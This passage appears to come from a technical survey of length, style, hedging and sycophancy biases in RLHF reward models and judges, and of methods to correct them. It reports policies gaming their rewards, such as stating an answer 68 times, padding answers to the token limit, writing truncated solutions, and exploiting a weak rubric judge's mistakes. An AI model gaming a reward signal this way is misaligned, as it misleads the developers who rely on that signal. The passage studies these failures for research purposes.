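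Pooling answers to different prompts can also distort the curve. Preference training compares answers to the same prompt, so each prompt's average score is arbitrary. Suppose coding prompts get 400-token answers that score around 4, factual prompts get 100-token answers that score around 1, and length makes no difference within either group. A curve fitted to both groups rises by about 0.01 points per token. Subtracting it would wrongly penalize the longer of two answers to the same coding prompt. *One Bias After Another* found signs of this problem when later retesting the method with best-of-N.

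### Building the curve into the reward model

Local regression leaves the reward model as it is. FiMi-RM, a method from Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, uses the curve to retrain it. The first stage trains an ordinary reward model, length bias included. In the second, a small neural network sees only the length of each answer and learns to produce an output r̂ that correlates as strongly as possible with the reward r. The third stage trains the reward model further on the loss

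L = L_BT + |corr(r, r̂)|,

where L_BT is the usual Bradley–Terry loss on preference pairs and corr is the Pearson correlation. The first term keeps the reward model accurate and the second pushes its scores away from anything predictable from length. Training alternates between the two networks every eight steps, so the small network can follow whatever length bias remains.

The fitted curve was close to a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases dipped slightly. A constant penalty per token that suits short answers would therefore be too high for long ones. Local regression could also follow such a curve because it assumes linearity only locally, although Zhao and colleagues criticize it for assuming linearity. They did not compare the two methods.

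On the test data, the ordinary reward model, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, agreed with the human label in 80.7% of pairs where people preferred the longer answer and in 56.9% where they preferred the shorter one. Retraining with FiMi-RM changed these figures to 73.6% and 65.7%. Overall accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.8%, because people preferred the longer answer in 58% of the pairs, so favoring length had helped the ordinary model match their labels. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, overall accuracy rose from 66.4% to 67.3%.

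Zhao and colleagues then relabeled 8,000 preference pairs with each reward model and ran DPO. Switching from the ordinary reward model to FiMi-RM shortened the Qwen policy's answers from 254 tokens to 174. It also raised the policy's win rate against the starting model from 58.6% to 62.2% with length control, and from 61.7% to 67.3% without it. The unadjusted gain matters more, since a judge biased toward length would have penalized the shorter answers. Gemma's results showed the same pattern, with smaller gains. Zhao and colleagues left out PPO because of its resource demands and sensitivity to settings, so they did not test the retrained reward model with a policy that keeps generating new answers in search of a higher score.

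### Projecting a direction out of the reward model

Token counts are a rough stand-in for whatever the reward model responds to. *One Bias After Another* looks for the bias in the model's internal activations instead. For each prompt and answer, a reward model computes a long vector of numbers, h, and usually turns it into a score with a final linear layer, r = w·h + c. To find a direction for verbosity, the researchers collected pairs of correct solutions to the same problems, one concise and one verbose. They averaged h over each group, subtracted one average from the other and scaled the difference to length one. The resulting vector p is the estimated direction, and projection removes the part of h that lies along it:

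h′ = h − α(p·h)p.

When the strength α is 1, the subtraction removes the entire component along p. To remove several biases at once, the researchers first make the bias directions perpendicular to one another and then subtract the component along each.

Putting h′ through the linear layer gives

r′ = r − α(p·h)(w·p),

so projection is also a subtraction from the score. The factor p·h measures how strongly the verbosity direction is present in this answer, and w·p is what the reward model pays for it. If they are 3 and 0.2, projection takes off 0.6 points. Where the reward model dislikes verbosity, w·p is negative and the correction adds points.

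The length test used school mathematics problems. Each problem had an incorrect solution (184 words on average), a correct one (171 words) and a verbose rewrite of the correct one (477 words). The table gives the percentage of cases in which each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, before and after projection.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution |
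|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, has the usual bias toward longer answers. It couldn't tell right from wrong when solutions were of similar length, yet it chose the correct solution 84% of the time when it was the longer one. The four newer models penalize verbosity. Their accuracy fell by 7.5 to 25 points when a correct solution became wordier, probably because their developers overcorrected for length bias when curating the training data. Projection closed most of the gap for four of the five models, but only about a quarter of it for Skywork-Llama.

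These results also show a risk in fitting curves to ordinary answers. On RewardBench 2, a newer and more varied benchmark, the four models' scores rose with length, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. A curve fitted to those scores would slope upward, and subtracting it would penalize length in models that already penalize padding. The longer answers in that benchmark may deserve their higher scores because they contain more good content. The verbose rewrites avoid this problem by holding correctness fixed.

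Hedging was a larger problem than length for most models. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6 points on average. After they projected out a hedging direction, the change for individual models ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6. The remaining preference was mostly sensible. When a reward model ranked the plain answers correctly, it still tended to prefer the direct version of the correct answer, and when it ranked them incorrectly, it usually preferred the hedged version.

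The projection strength, α, had to be chosen more carefully for explicit confidence labels. The researchers attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and measured the correlation between each model's preferred label and correctness. Full projection raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen 8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama, whose preferences were already informative. At half strength, Skywork-Llama's correlation stayed at 0.35. An α of 1.5 left hardly any correlation in either model.

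The reward models' scores also depended on an answer's position in the list of options. On multiple-choice mathematics, DeBERTa's accuracy had a standard deviation of 28 points across positions of the correct option, and projection reduced that to 4. The newer models started with smaller biases and changed less, some not at all.

Projecting out the length, hedging and position directions together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. *One Bias After Another* reports this as no significant degradation, but its test allowed a loss of up to 5 points, which is about the spread among the top five reward models on that leaderboard. Projecting out length alone lowered AllenAI-Llama's accuracy by nearly 2 points.

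### Sycophancy and familiar writing styles

Projection failed on sycophancy. The researchers took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. The models then sided with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. Projecting out a direction for agreement often reduced harmful agreement, with users who were wrong, but it also reduced helpful agreement, with users who were right. Helpful agreement was measured on questions the model would otherwise get wrong. For Skywork-Qwen 8B on one set of tasks, harmful agreement fell from 37% to 16% and helpful agreement from 57% to 17%. For AllenAI-Llama on the mathematics questions, helpful agreement fell from 96% to 28% and harmful agreement rose from 76% to 89%.

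The likely reason is that agreement with a correct user and agreement with a mistaken one look alike in the activations, so a single direction can't remove one and spare the other. A linear classifier could separate verbose from concise answers almost perfectly in the four newer models, but it scored only between 0.49 and 0.77 when separating the two kinds of agreement, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

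The other bias that *One Bias After Another* classes as resistant is a preference for the style of particular language models. The researchers measured how much more probable an answer was under one language model than under nine others, then correlated that number with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models favored text typical of Qwen 2.5 7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37.

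The evidence that projection can't fix style bias is weaker than the evidence for sycophancy. The paper plausibly argues that style depends on the prompt and is entangled with content. But in its classifier test, after one direction was removed, styles were about as hard to tell apart as concise and verbose answers. A direct test of the projected rewards would be more convincing.

### Editing individual neurons

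Shinoda and colleagues intervene on individual neurons in the reward model. They measured five cues in 500 benchmark examples: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and the share of words repeated from the question. For each cue, they picked the neurons whose activity correlated most strongly with it, positively or negatively. They then fixed these neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, at their median values during scoring, so the neurons no longer respond to differences between answers. They chose the numbers of neurons by searching for the best settings on the same 500 examples.

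The edit avoids the overcorrection that local regression caused on RM-Bench, but largely because it changes little. FsfairX had picked the plainer correct answer 49.8% of the time, and after the edit it did so 49.0% of the time. The second reward model improved from 45.7% to 47.6%. The policies that DPO produced with these rewards tell a similar story. These are the results for Llama 3 8B trained with FsfairX:

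| Correction | Length-controlled win rate | Unadjusted win rate | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8 | 49.7 | 2368 |
| Length penalty | 44.0 | 46.9 | 1881 |
| Local regression | 43.1 | 47.1 | 1929 |
| Neuron editing | 39.5 | 51.2 | 2345 |

Neuron editing improved both win rates slightly but left the answers almost as long as before. The other two corrections shortened the answers by about a fifth but lowered the unadjusted win rate. As with R-DPO's summaries, that drop could reflect missing content or the judge's bias toward longer answers. Neuron editing in this form does too little for a developer who wants to stop answers from growing.

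### Length offsets and a pass mark for a frozen critic

Every method so far leaves a continuous score, and the policy can still exploit any length effect that survives the correction. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a policy is trained on such a score. Their scorer is a critic, the network that PPO uses to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will earn, rather than a prompted judge or a reward model trained on preferences. This critic learned from more than half a million solutions to mathematics problems that a program had marked right or wrong, so its score approximates the probability that a solution is correct. Li and colleagues froze it and used it as the only reward for a 4-billion-parameter model.

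The critic gives shorter answers higher scores. Among solutions to the same problem with the same outcome, its score had a correlation of −0.43 with length. In an early run that used the raw score as the reward, the policy shortened its answers by 73% within 100 steps and almost stopped reasoning. Its accuracy fell by 17 points.

To estimate the bias, Li and colleagues sorted solutions into ten length ranges. Within each range, they measured how far the scores of correct solutions lay from the average for all correct solutions, did the same for incorrect ones, and took the mean of the two as the offset for that length. Because each comparison is between solutions with the same outcome, the offsets don't include the real tendency of long solutions to be wrong more often. Local regression can't separate this tendency from the bias because it doesn't use correctness labels.

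They trained four policies on the continuous score, one without offsets and three with increasingly complete ones. Strength is the spread of the offsets among eight answers to one problem, divided by the score gap between right and wrong answers. Accuracy is measured on AIME 2026, a set of 30 competition problems on which the starting model scored 21.2%.

| Strength of the correction | Change in answer length | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
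|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −35% | 23.8 | 17.1 |
| 16% | −4% | 24.2 | 22.1 |
| 34% | +13% | 25.4 | 19.6 |
| 56% | +34% | 29.2 | 16.2 |

Without offsets, the policy shortened its answers. With the full offsets, it lengthened them until nearly all hit the token limit. The offsets are right only on average. In a check of such offsets on a large sample, longer correct solutions still scored lower after the subtraction, and longer incorrect ones now scored higher. These runs also had no KL penalty, so nothing in the reward limited how far the policy could move to exploit a small remaining advantage. At the highest offset strength, the policy's accuracy first rose above the 25.0% peak of a policy trained on verified answers, then collapsed. By the end of that run, it was stating its answer 68 times per solution, up from about twice.

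The version that Li and colleagues adopted turns the corrected score into pass or fail:

reward = 1 if v − b(|y|) > τ, and 0 otherwise,

where v is the critic's score, b the offset and τ the pass mark. They set τ at 0.52, so that the share of passes in a sample of 512 solutions matched the share that was really correct. A solution that scores 0.80 now earns the same as one that scores 0.95, so once a solution has passed, changing its length brings nothing more. Length can pay only by carrying a solution over the pass mark. That is rarer with this critic than it might be with others, because it scores most correct solutions near 1 and most incorrect ones near 0.

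In three runs of 310 to 378 steps, answer length stayed within 13% of its starting value. After 300 steps, one of these policies averaged 41.1% on four test sets, compared with 40.0% for the starting model and 41.8% for training on verified answers. In a run with only the pass mark, set at 0.6, and no offsets, answers shrank by 20% in 100 steps and accuracy fell by 4 points. Even with both the pass mark and the offsets, the policy slowly found incorrect solutions that passed. The pass rate was up to 1 point above the true success rate at the start and about 5 points above it by step 300.

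Using this method for open-ended answers would require a labeled sample, both to compute offsets among answers of equal quality and to set the pass mark. A pass mark also discards the difference between adequate and excellent answers, so a group in which every answer passes would give GRPO no training signal.

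## Training the reward model to separate quality from style

Correcting scores after the reward model produces them can remove only the biases that someone thought to measure. Adjusting for length, for example, doesn't remove a preference for confident phrasing. Some researchers therefore argue for preventing the reward model from learning such biases during training. Developers can try this only if they train their own reward model, so it isn't an option with a closed judge.

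Preference training makes biases easy to learn because a reward model lowers its loss by using any feature that helps predict which answer won, and the labels don't record why it won. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) added false labels to about 70,000 ordinary preference pairs. In only 0.7% of the training pairs, an answer in bold type beat the identical answer without bold, and in 1.4% a list won for its formatting alone. The resulting reward model preferred bold text in 89% of test pairs and lists in 92.5%. Leaving out the false labels brought both figures back to about 50%, but in real preference data nobody knows which labels are due to formatting.

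Researchers have tried to keep biases out by changing the reward model's structure, its loss function and its training data.

### A second score that absorbs length

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose Lips Sink Ships*, train a large reward model and a small one together. The loss uses the sum of their scores:

−log σ([r_main(y_w) + r_small(y_w)] − [r_main(y_l) + r_small(y_l)]),

where y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. The small model has little capacity and receives noisy inputs, so it can pick up length but not much meaning. After training, developers discard it and use the main model alone. The method is called a product of experts, because adding two scores multiplies the exponentials in the Bradley–Terry formula.

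As in R-DPO, the main model then learns mostly from pairs where length doesn't predict the winner. If the small model scores the longer answer 1 point higher and the main model scores both answers equally, a pair that the shorter answer won has about 2.7 times the weight of a pair that the longer answer won.

The split may not be clean, however. The small model may learn to reward some real quality, which developers then throw away, and the main model may still learn to reward length to some extent.

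Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) put both scores inside one reward model in *ODIN*. Two linear heads read the same internal activations h. One produces a quality score, r_Q = w_Q·h, and the other a length score, r_L = w_L·h. The loss is

L = L_BT(r_Q + r_L) + λ_L·(|corr(r_Q, length)| − corr(r_L, length)) + λ_O·|w_Q·w_L|.

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, applied to the sum of the two scores. The second pushes the quality score's correlation with length toward zero and the length score's correlation toward one. The third keeps the two weight vectors perpendicular, so the heads don't use the same direction in the activations. Policy training uses only the quality head's score as the reward.

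ODIN almost eliminated the reward's correlation with length. Chen and colleagues trained many 7-billion-parameter policies and plotted their win scores against the length of their answers. At a given length, the best ODIN policies generally beat the best policies trained with an ordinary reward, including some with a tuned length penalty. This comparison holds length fixed, so a judge's preference for long answers can't explain the gain.

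Two later groups rebuilt ODIN and found little or no benefit. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) used a 3-billion-parameter model. The ODIN policy's answers were half as long as an ordinary PPO policy's, but its length-controlled win rate was 12.2%, compared with 19.0% for ordinary PPO and 17.0% before PPO. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested only the reward model, on solutions to mathematics problems. ODIN raised accuracy from 67.9% to 68.8% on familiar datasets and from 83.0% to 83.2% on new ones.

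Neither test repeats the original comparison. Kim and colleagues compared a single ODIN policy with policies that wrote much longer answers, and Yang and colleagues trained no policy with ODIN. Kim and colleagues' reward models scored close to chance on RewardBench, at 49.6% for ODIN and 48.6% for the ordinary model. If a reward model has learned little about quality, removing the effect of length from its reward leaves the policy with mostly noise to optimize. ODIN's gains may therefore depend on how good the reward model is to begin with.

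ODIN's loss can also leave length effects in the reward, because correlation detects only linear relationships. If answers of 100, 200 and 300 tokens score 0, 1 and 0, the correlation between score and length is zero, yet a policy would still learn to write 200-token answers.

### What counterfactual invariance demands

A causal approach starts from a graph of what influences the preference label. Simplified, the graph in Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), *Beyond Reward Hacking*, has two arrows leading to the label:

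quality → label ← length.

People prefer better answers, and some also prefer longer answers regardless of quality. An ordinary reward model learns both preferences. The aim is to train one that learns only the preference for better answers.

Counterfactual invariance makes this aim precise. Let T(z) be an answer as it would have been with length z and nothing else changed. A reward r is counterfactually invariant to length if

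r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all lengths z and z′.

A 100-word explanation of the tides must then get the same score as a 200-word explanation with the same content. A longer answer can still score higher if it contains more information.

Ordinary preference data can't show whether a reward model meets this definition, because each answer appears at only one length. Wang and colleagues therefore enforce a condition that they can measure, which is that the reward is statistically independent of length. Short, medium and long answers must all have the same distribution of scores. To push the reward model toward this, they sort answers into length ranges and add a penalty to the loss:

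L = L_BT + λ · Σ MMD(P_m, P_m′).

Here P_m is the distribution of rewards in range m, and the sum runs over all pairs of ranges. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the gap between two distributions using the function, from a family of smooth functions, whose average differs most between them. MMD is the square of that difference. With a suitable family, it is zero only if the distributions are identical, so it detects nonlinear relationships that ODIN's correlation term misses.

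Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, under their graph, independence is necessary but not sufficient for invariance. Suppose that long answers score 1 and short ones 0 on requests for advice, and that these scores are reversed on factual questions. If both kinds of prompt are equally common, half of the long answers and half of the short ones score 1, so the penalty is zero. But every score still depends on length, and a policy would learn to give long answers to requests for advice and short answers to factual questions.

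The condition can also be too strict because, like local regression, it assumes that answers of different lengths are equally good on average. A conditional version of the penalty relaxes this assumption by comparing length ranges separately for preferred and rejected answers. Long answers can then have a higher average score if people prefer them more often.

Wang and colleagues got their clearest results on flattery. They built training data in which 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones began with "Yes, you are right." After PPO with an ordinary reward model, 93% of test prompts had the phrase in all 50 sampled answers. The unconditional penalty reduced that share to 63% and the conditional one to 20%.

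The paper reports its length results only as plots. Policies trained with the regularized reward model mostly did better against the starting model than policies trained with an ordinary reward and a length penalty. Stronger regularization also made the reward model rank shorter answers higher among 50 samples. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a reduction in bias, though beyond some point, favoring shorter answers would itself be a bias.

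The conditional and unconditional versions can differ widely in accuracy. In one test, models classified reviews after training on data that tied positive reviews to particular topics. On restaurant reviews that mentioned the topic, both versions were more than 97% accurate, compared with about 70% for the ordinary reward model. On movie reviews, the unconditional version averaged 88%, the ordinary reward model 74% and the conditional version 58%.

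### Penalizing information about length

Li, Cheng and colleagues' method, DIR, uses mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another and is zero only if the two are independent. As the reward model trains, a small classifier takes the difference between its activations for two answers and predicts which answer is longer. The penalty is the average over pairs i of

log q(b_i | H_i) − average over j of log q(b_j | H_i),

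where b_i records which answer in pair i is longer, H_i stands for the activations and q is the classifier's probability. The second part uses labels from all the pairs in the batch. If the activations reveal nothing about length, the classifier finds the true label no more likely than a label from another pair, and the penalty is zero.

This goes further than making the score independent of length, because it tries to remove length information from the activations. If it fully succeeded, the reward model couldn't represent which answer is longer, so it couldn't identify which one respects a word limit when a prompt sets one.

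In practice, DIR removed only a little of the length effect. On RM-Bench, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.53 to 0.47. Li, Cheng and colleagues then trained two policies with PPO, using several rewards, and averaged accuracy over nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction following:

| Reward | Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | Llama 3 8B, less heavily trained |
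|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 62.8 | 55.7 |
| Ordinary reward model | 63.3 | 56.9 |
| Ordinary, minus 0.001 per token | 61.4 | 56.5 |
| Product of experts | 63.1 | 57.9 |
| DIR | 66.2 | 59.3 |

The product of experts does slightly worse than the ordinary reward model on one policy and slightly better on the other. DIR does best on both, but about three quarters of its gain over the first starting model comes from a single trivia benchmark, where accuracy rose from 33% to 56%. PPO on general prompts is unlikely to teach that many new facts, so the policy may have started answering in a form the benchmark accepts. On a benchmark of difficult user requests, the DIR policy won 54% of comparisons with the baseline while writing 679 tokens on average instead of 754.

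DIR can target two cues at once, but it then removes less of each than when it targets one alone. In one experiment by Li, Cheng and colleagues, the length penalty alone lowered the correlation between reward and length from 0.48 to 0.42, while penalizing both length and flattery lowered it to 0.44. When the worse answer opened with a flattering phrase, the ordinary reward model was right 82.6% of the time, compared with 88.6% with the flattery penalty alone and 84.4% with both penalties.

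### Doing without a list of cues

ODIN, the MMD penalty and DIR all require developers to name the surface cue in advance, so they don't solve the problem that motivated the move away from subtraction. Two methods from 2026 are designed to work without a named cue.

CausalRM, from Yang and colleagues, compresses the reward model's activations into two lists of numbers. The first, with 128 numbers, is meant to hold whatever should determine the reward, and the second, with 512, holds everything else. The reward head takes only the shorter list as input. A second head predicts preferences from the longer list, and training adjusts the encoder to make that prediction fail, so information that helps predict preferences has to move to the shorter list. A loss term requires the two lists together to reconstruct the original activations, which prevents the encoder from discarding information. Two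 further terms limit how much information each list can carry.

The argument for this design is weaker if longer answers win more often in the training data. Length then helps to predict preferences, so these terms can push the encoder to put length in the list that determines the reward. Yang and colleagues prove that the right factors are recoverable under certain conditions, including enough variation in the data, but they acknowledge that recovering causes from preference data alone remains an open problem in general.

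The measured results are better than this objection suggests. Yang and colleagues grouped correct mathematics solutions by length and calculated the standard deviation of the average reward across groups. It was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.09 for the MMD penalty and 0.12 for ODIN, even though the last two target length directly. They also trained policies with PPO on mathematics, where a correctness check measures the true reward. On familiar datasets, accuracy was 66.9% before training, 67.8% with an ordinary reward model and 74.0% with CausalRM. It's not clear why CausalRM separates length so well. The limits on information may matter, since removing both lowered the reward model's accuracy by about 10 points.

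Compression alone can fail badly. InfoRM, an earlier method, limits the information in the activations without splitting them. Its reward model was almost as accurate as the ordinary one on fixed test answers (66.1% against 67.9%), but the policy trained on it solved only 48.0% of the problems. The policy had begun to write truncated solutions that lacked the final answer in the required format.

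Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) present CARP in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*. It rewards answers that clearly respond to their prompt. CARP trains a decoder to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from a representation of an answer. The decoder's squared error, s, should be small when the answer stays on the subject. Each training prompt comes with four answers from different sources, so the decoder learns to rely on what they share instead of on one writer's style.

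The decoder had a lower error on an original answer than on a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time. Between preferred and rejected answers, it did no better than chance, so s doesn't measure quality on its own. Lu and colleagues use it to adjust the preference loss:

−log σ(r_w − r_l + k·(s_w − s_l)).

A reward model that fits this loss learns the ordinary reward minus k·s. CARP therefore also subtracts a penalty from the reward, but it penalizes distance from the prompt instead of length or formatting.

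The effect on answers selected with best-of-8 sampling was small. Their length-controlled win rate rose from 48.3% to 49.9%, their unadjusted win rate stayed at 41.0%, and they became 3% shorter. CARP is also predictably weaker on harmful requests, because a good refusal can look off-topic. Accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench fell from 83.2% to 79.1% with a 2-billion-parameter model and from 89.7% to 88.2% with a 9-billion-parameter one, even though CARP switches off the extra term in extreme cases.

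### Training pairs that break the link

Developers can also add training pairs in which the surface cue no longer predicts the winner. The easiest way is to reuse answers from other prompts, as *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) does. Suppose a prompt asks how to remove a wine stain. One new pair compares a 60-word answer about blotting and salt with a 300-word bulleted essay on the causes of the First World War, and the relevant answer is labeled the winner. Another pair puts the essay and a short, weaker answer about the war under the wine-stain prompt. The essay won under its own prompt, but this pair is labeled a tie because neither answer helps with the stain. A reward model that adds points for length or bullets will wrongly prefer the essay in both pairs.

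RRM needs no rewriting and no list of cues. Liu and colleagues used DPO to train policies on preferences from either an ordinary reward model or RRM. The length-controlled win rate was 33.5% with the ordinary model and 52.5% with RRM, one of the largest gains for any method of this kind. When Lu and colleagues rebuilt RRM for a 9-billion-parameter reward model, it raised overall accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2% to 85.9% but lowered accuracy on the safety section from 89.7% to 81.0%. They had to change how the method handles ties, which may have affected the result.

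A reward model could rank all the pairs with borrowed answers correctly by rewarding length only when an answer is on topic. A policy's answers are nearly always on topic, so longer ones could still earn extra reward. RRM's results suggest that reward models don't fully learn to do this, but nothing in the added pairs prevents it.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh, et al., 2025) introduces CROME, which adds training pairs that differ in one real quality. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy or completeness, then rewrites an answer to change just one of them. If the question is why bread rises, the rewrite might claim that yeast produces oxygen instead of carbon dioxide and change nothing else. The original is the preferred answer in that pair. The language model also improves weaker answers, and in those pairs the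 rewrite is preferred.

CROME places many of the same pairs under an unrelated question and labels them ties. The loss for a tie is

−½ · [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

where Δ is the difference between the two scores. It is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 0.81 for a difference of 1 and 1.13 for a difference of 2. The ties matter because improving an answer often lengthens it. Without them, the new pairs could strengthen the link between length and winning. In Srivastava and colleagues' experiments, every version with ties was more robust than the version without them.

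CROME scored 87.8% on RewardBench with a 9-billion-parameter model that compares two answers directly, while RRM scored 82.5% and ordinary training scored 81.2%. Much of the gain came from safety questions. Srivastava and colleagues then used the reward models to pick the best of N answers and had GPT-4 compare the picks. At N = 4, CROME won 28% of comparisons against the ordinary reward model and lost 14%. At N = 32, it won 45% and lost 22%. Excluding ties, it won about 67% in both cases, so its advantage held steady as optimization increased, at least up to 32 samples. GPT-4's preferences may have affected these results.

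Kim and colleagues' method comes closest to the definition of counterfactual invariance, because it changes length while trying to keep content fixed. They began with 50,000 pairs in which the longer answer had won. Suppose a 150-word answer about reheating rice beat a 60-word one. GPT-4o mini cuts the long answer to 60 words without changing its meaning. If a reward model now scores the original 60-word answer higher, Kim and colleagues conclude that the long answer had won because of its length, and they add a training pair in which the original 60-word answer beats the shortened one. By this test, 47% of the longer answers had won because of their length. They also add pairs of equal length in which an answer beats a version of itself with worse content, such as one missing a key fact.

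The resulting PPO policy had a length-controlled win rate of 37.2%, compared with 19.0% for ordinary PPO. Its unadjusted win rate was also higher, at 32.6% compared with 28.5%, even though its answers were little more than half as long. A judge's bias toward short answers probably doesn't explain this, since the ODIN policy wrote similarly short answers and won only 11.3% of its unadjusted comparisons.

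But the retrained reward model was right only 50.6% of the time on RewardBench, where guessing would score about 50%. On human comparisons in which the shorter answer had won, its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%, which is also about chance. These scores show that the preference for length had gone, but not that the reward model could recognize quality. It is hard to see how such a model could train a much better policy, so the result needs repeating with a stronger reward model. Also, a reward model rather than people labeled the pairs used to correct for length after the rewrite.

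### Why preference data cannot settle the causes

Preference data alone can't determine which causal graph is right. Two groups of labelers could both prefer the longer answer 70% of the time for different reasons. The first likes length itself, while the second cares only about content, and the longer answers it sees usually contain more. Both groups could produce the same data, so a reward model trained on that data can't distinguish between them. A length correction would help with the first group but remove real quality from the reward with the second.

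Preference labels alone can't determine which features are quality and which are style, so each method needs another basis for deciding. ODIN, the MMD penalty and DIR rely on a developer's assumption that length is irrelevant, while prompt-dependent length weights and response-conditioned training allow for cases where it matters. RRM assumes that an off-topic answer deserves no credit for its other features, which is hard to dispute but applies to few of the responses a reward model scores during policy training. CROME uses a language model to identify what counts as quality. Developers then don't have to list every bias, but if the language model leaves out a quality that readers value, the new training pairs won't preserve its effect on the reward.

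A developer could test the assumption by asking people to compare answers with the same content but different lengths. Producing those answers is difficult because language models rarely change just one thing when they rewrite. Shortening an answer may remove a useful example, and lengthening it may introduce a mistake. Srivastava and colleagues found this problem when they tried treating paraphrases as ties, since a paraphrase can accidentally change the content. Kim and colleagues used a classifier to check that their rewrites had kept or changed the meaning as intended, but it rejected only about 1% of them, so either the rewrites were very good or the check was lenient.

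Rewriting an answer with a language model also leaves traces of that model's phrasing. RATE, a method for measuring biases in reward models, deals with this by rewriting twice. Suppose a long answer scores 4.0 and its shortened version scores 3.4. The difference of 0.6 mixes the effect of length with the effect of the rewriter's phrasing. If the same language model then lengthens the short version and the result scores 3.7, both rewritten versions carry its phrasing, so the difference of 0.3 between them is a better estimate of the effect of length.

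Training pairs should also be built so that the rewriter's style doesn't reveal which answer is better. In Kim and colleagues' pairs of equal length, the original always beats GPT-4o mini's rewrite, so their reward model could pick the winner by learning to penalize GPT-4o mini's style. That might help explain the model's poor score on RewardBench. In CROME's pairs, rewrites win when they improve an answer and lose when they damage it. If the two kinds of pair are about equally common, the rewriter's style doesn't predict the winner.

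## Giving the judge a rubric or a reference answer

Developers can't retrain a closed judge, but they can change what it has to decide. When a judge rates an answer from 1 to 10, it must weigh accuracy, completeness, tone and layout against one another, and a preference for bullet points can affect the score unnoticed. Such preferences have less influence when the judge only checks whether the answer states a particular fact. This is the main argument for rubrics, which break quality into many narrow questions. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) adds that rubrics make rewards easier to interpret and control, since people can read each criterion and choose what to reward. A reference answer also narrows the judge's task, by giving it a good answer to compare with.

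### Scoring an answer with a rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the rubric reward as

R = [Σ₊ w_k·g_k + Σ₋ |w_k|·(1 − g_k)] / Σ|w_k|,

where w_k is the weight of criterion k, and g_k is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. Σ₊ runs over the criteria with positive weights, which describe what an answer should contain or do. Σ₋ runs over those with negative weights, which describe faults, and an answer earns a fault's weight by avoiding it. The reward always lies between 0 and 1.

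Suppose someone asks why we have leap years, and the policy writes: "Earth takes about 365¼ days to go around the Sun, so we add a day every four years to keep the calendar in step with the seasons."

| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that a year lasts about 365¼ days | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Says that the extra day keeps the calendar in step with the seasons | 3 | Yes | 3 |
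| Mentions that most century years, such as 1900, skip the extra day | 2 | No | 0 |
| Contains a factual error | −2 | No | 2 |

The reward is 10/12, or about 0.83. Adding a paragraph that praises the question would leave it at 0.83, whereas a judge with a length bonus would give a higher reward for the extra words. Adding one sentence about century years would raise the reward from 0.83 to 1.

The criteria need to be specific to work this way. Soumik gave five judges a general rubric that scored accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning from 1 to 5. The judges' agreement with human preferences changed by −1.0 to +2.2 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Rating clarity from 1 to 5 probably leaves almost as much room for taste as rating the whole answer.

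### How a policy exploits a rubric judge's mistakes

A judge can get even a narrow question wrong, and the policy earns reward whenever the judge credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet. To measure this, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on medical and science questions, using rubrics that language models wrote for each question. For each subject, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, and kept everything else the same.

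A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) regraded the answers but took no part in training. On answers from the starting model, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% of the criteria in each subject.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated an exploitation rate on 300 test prompts:

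exploitation rate = Σ w·N·J / Σ w·N.

The sums run over all criteria for all prompts. N is 1 if the training judge credits a criterion that it did not credit 25 steps earlier, and J is 1 if all three panel members mark that criterion as unmet. If the training judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. Counting only new credits focuses the measure on what the policy has just learned in training, and requiring a unanimous panel makes the measure conservative.

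| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |
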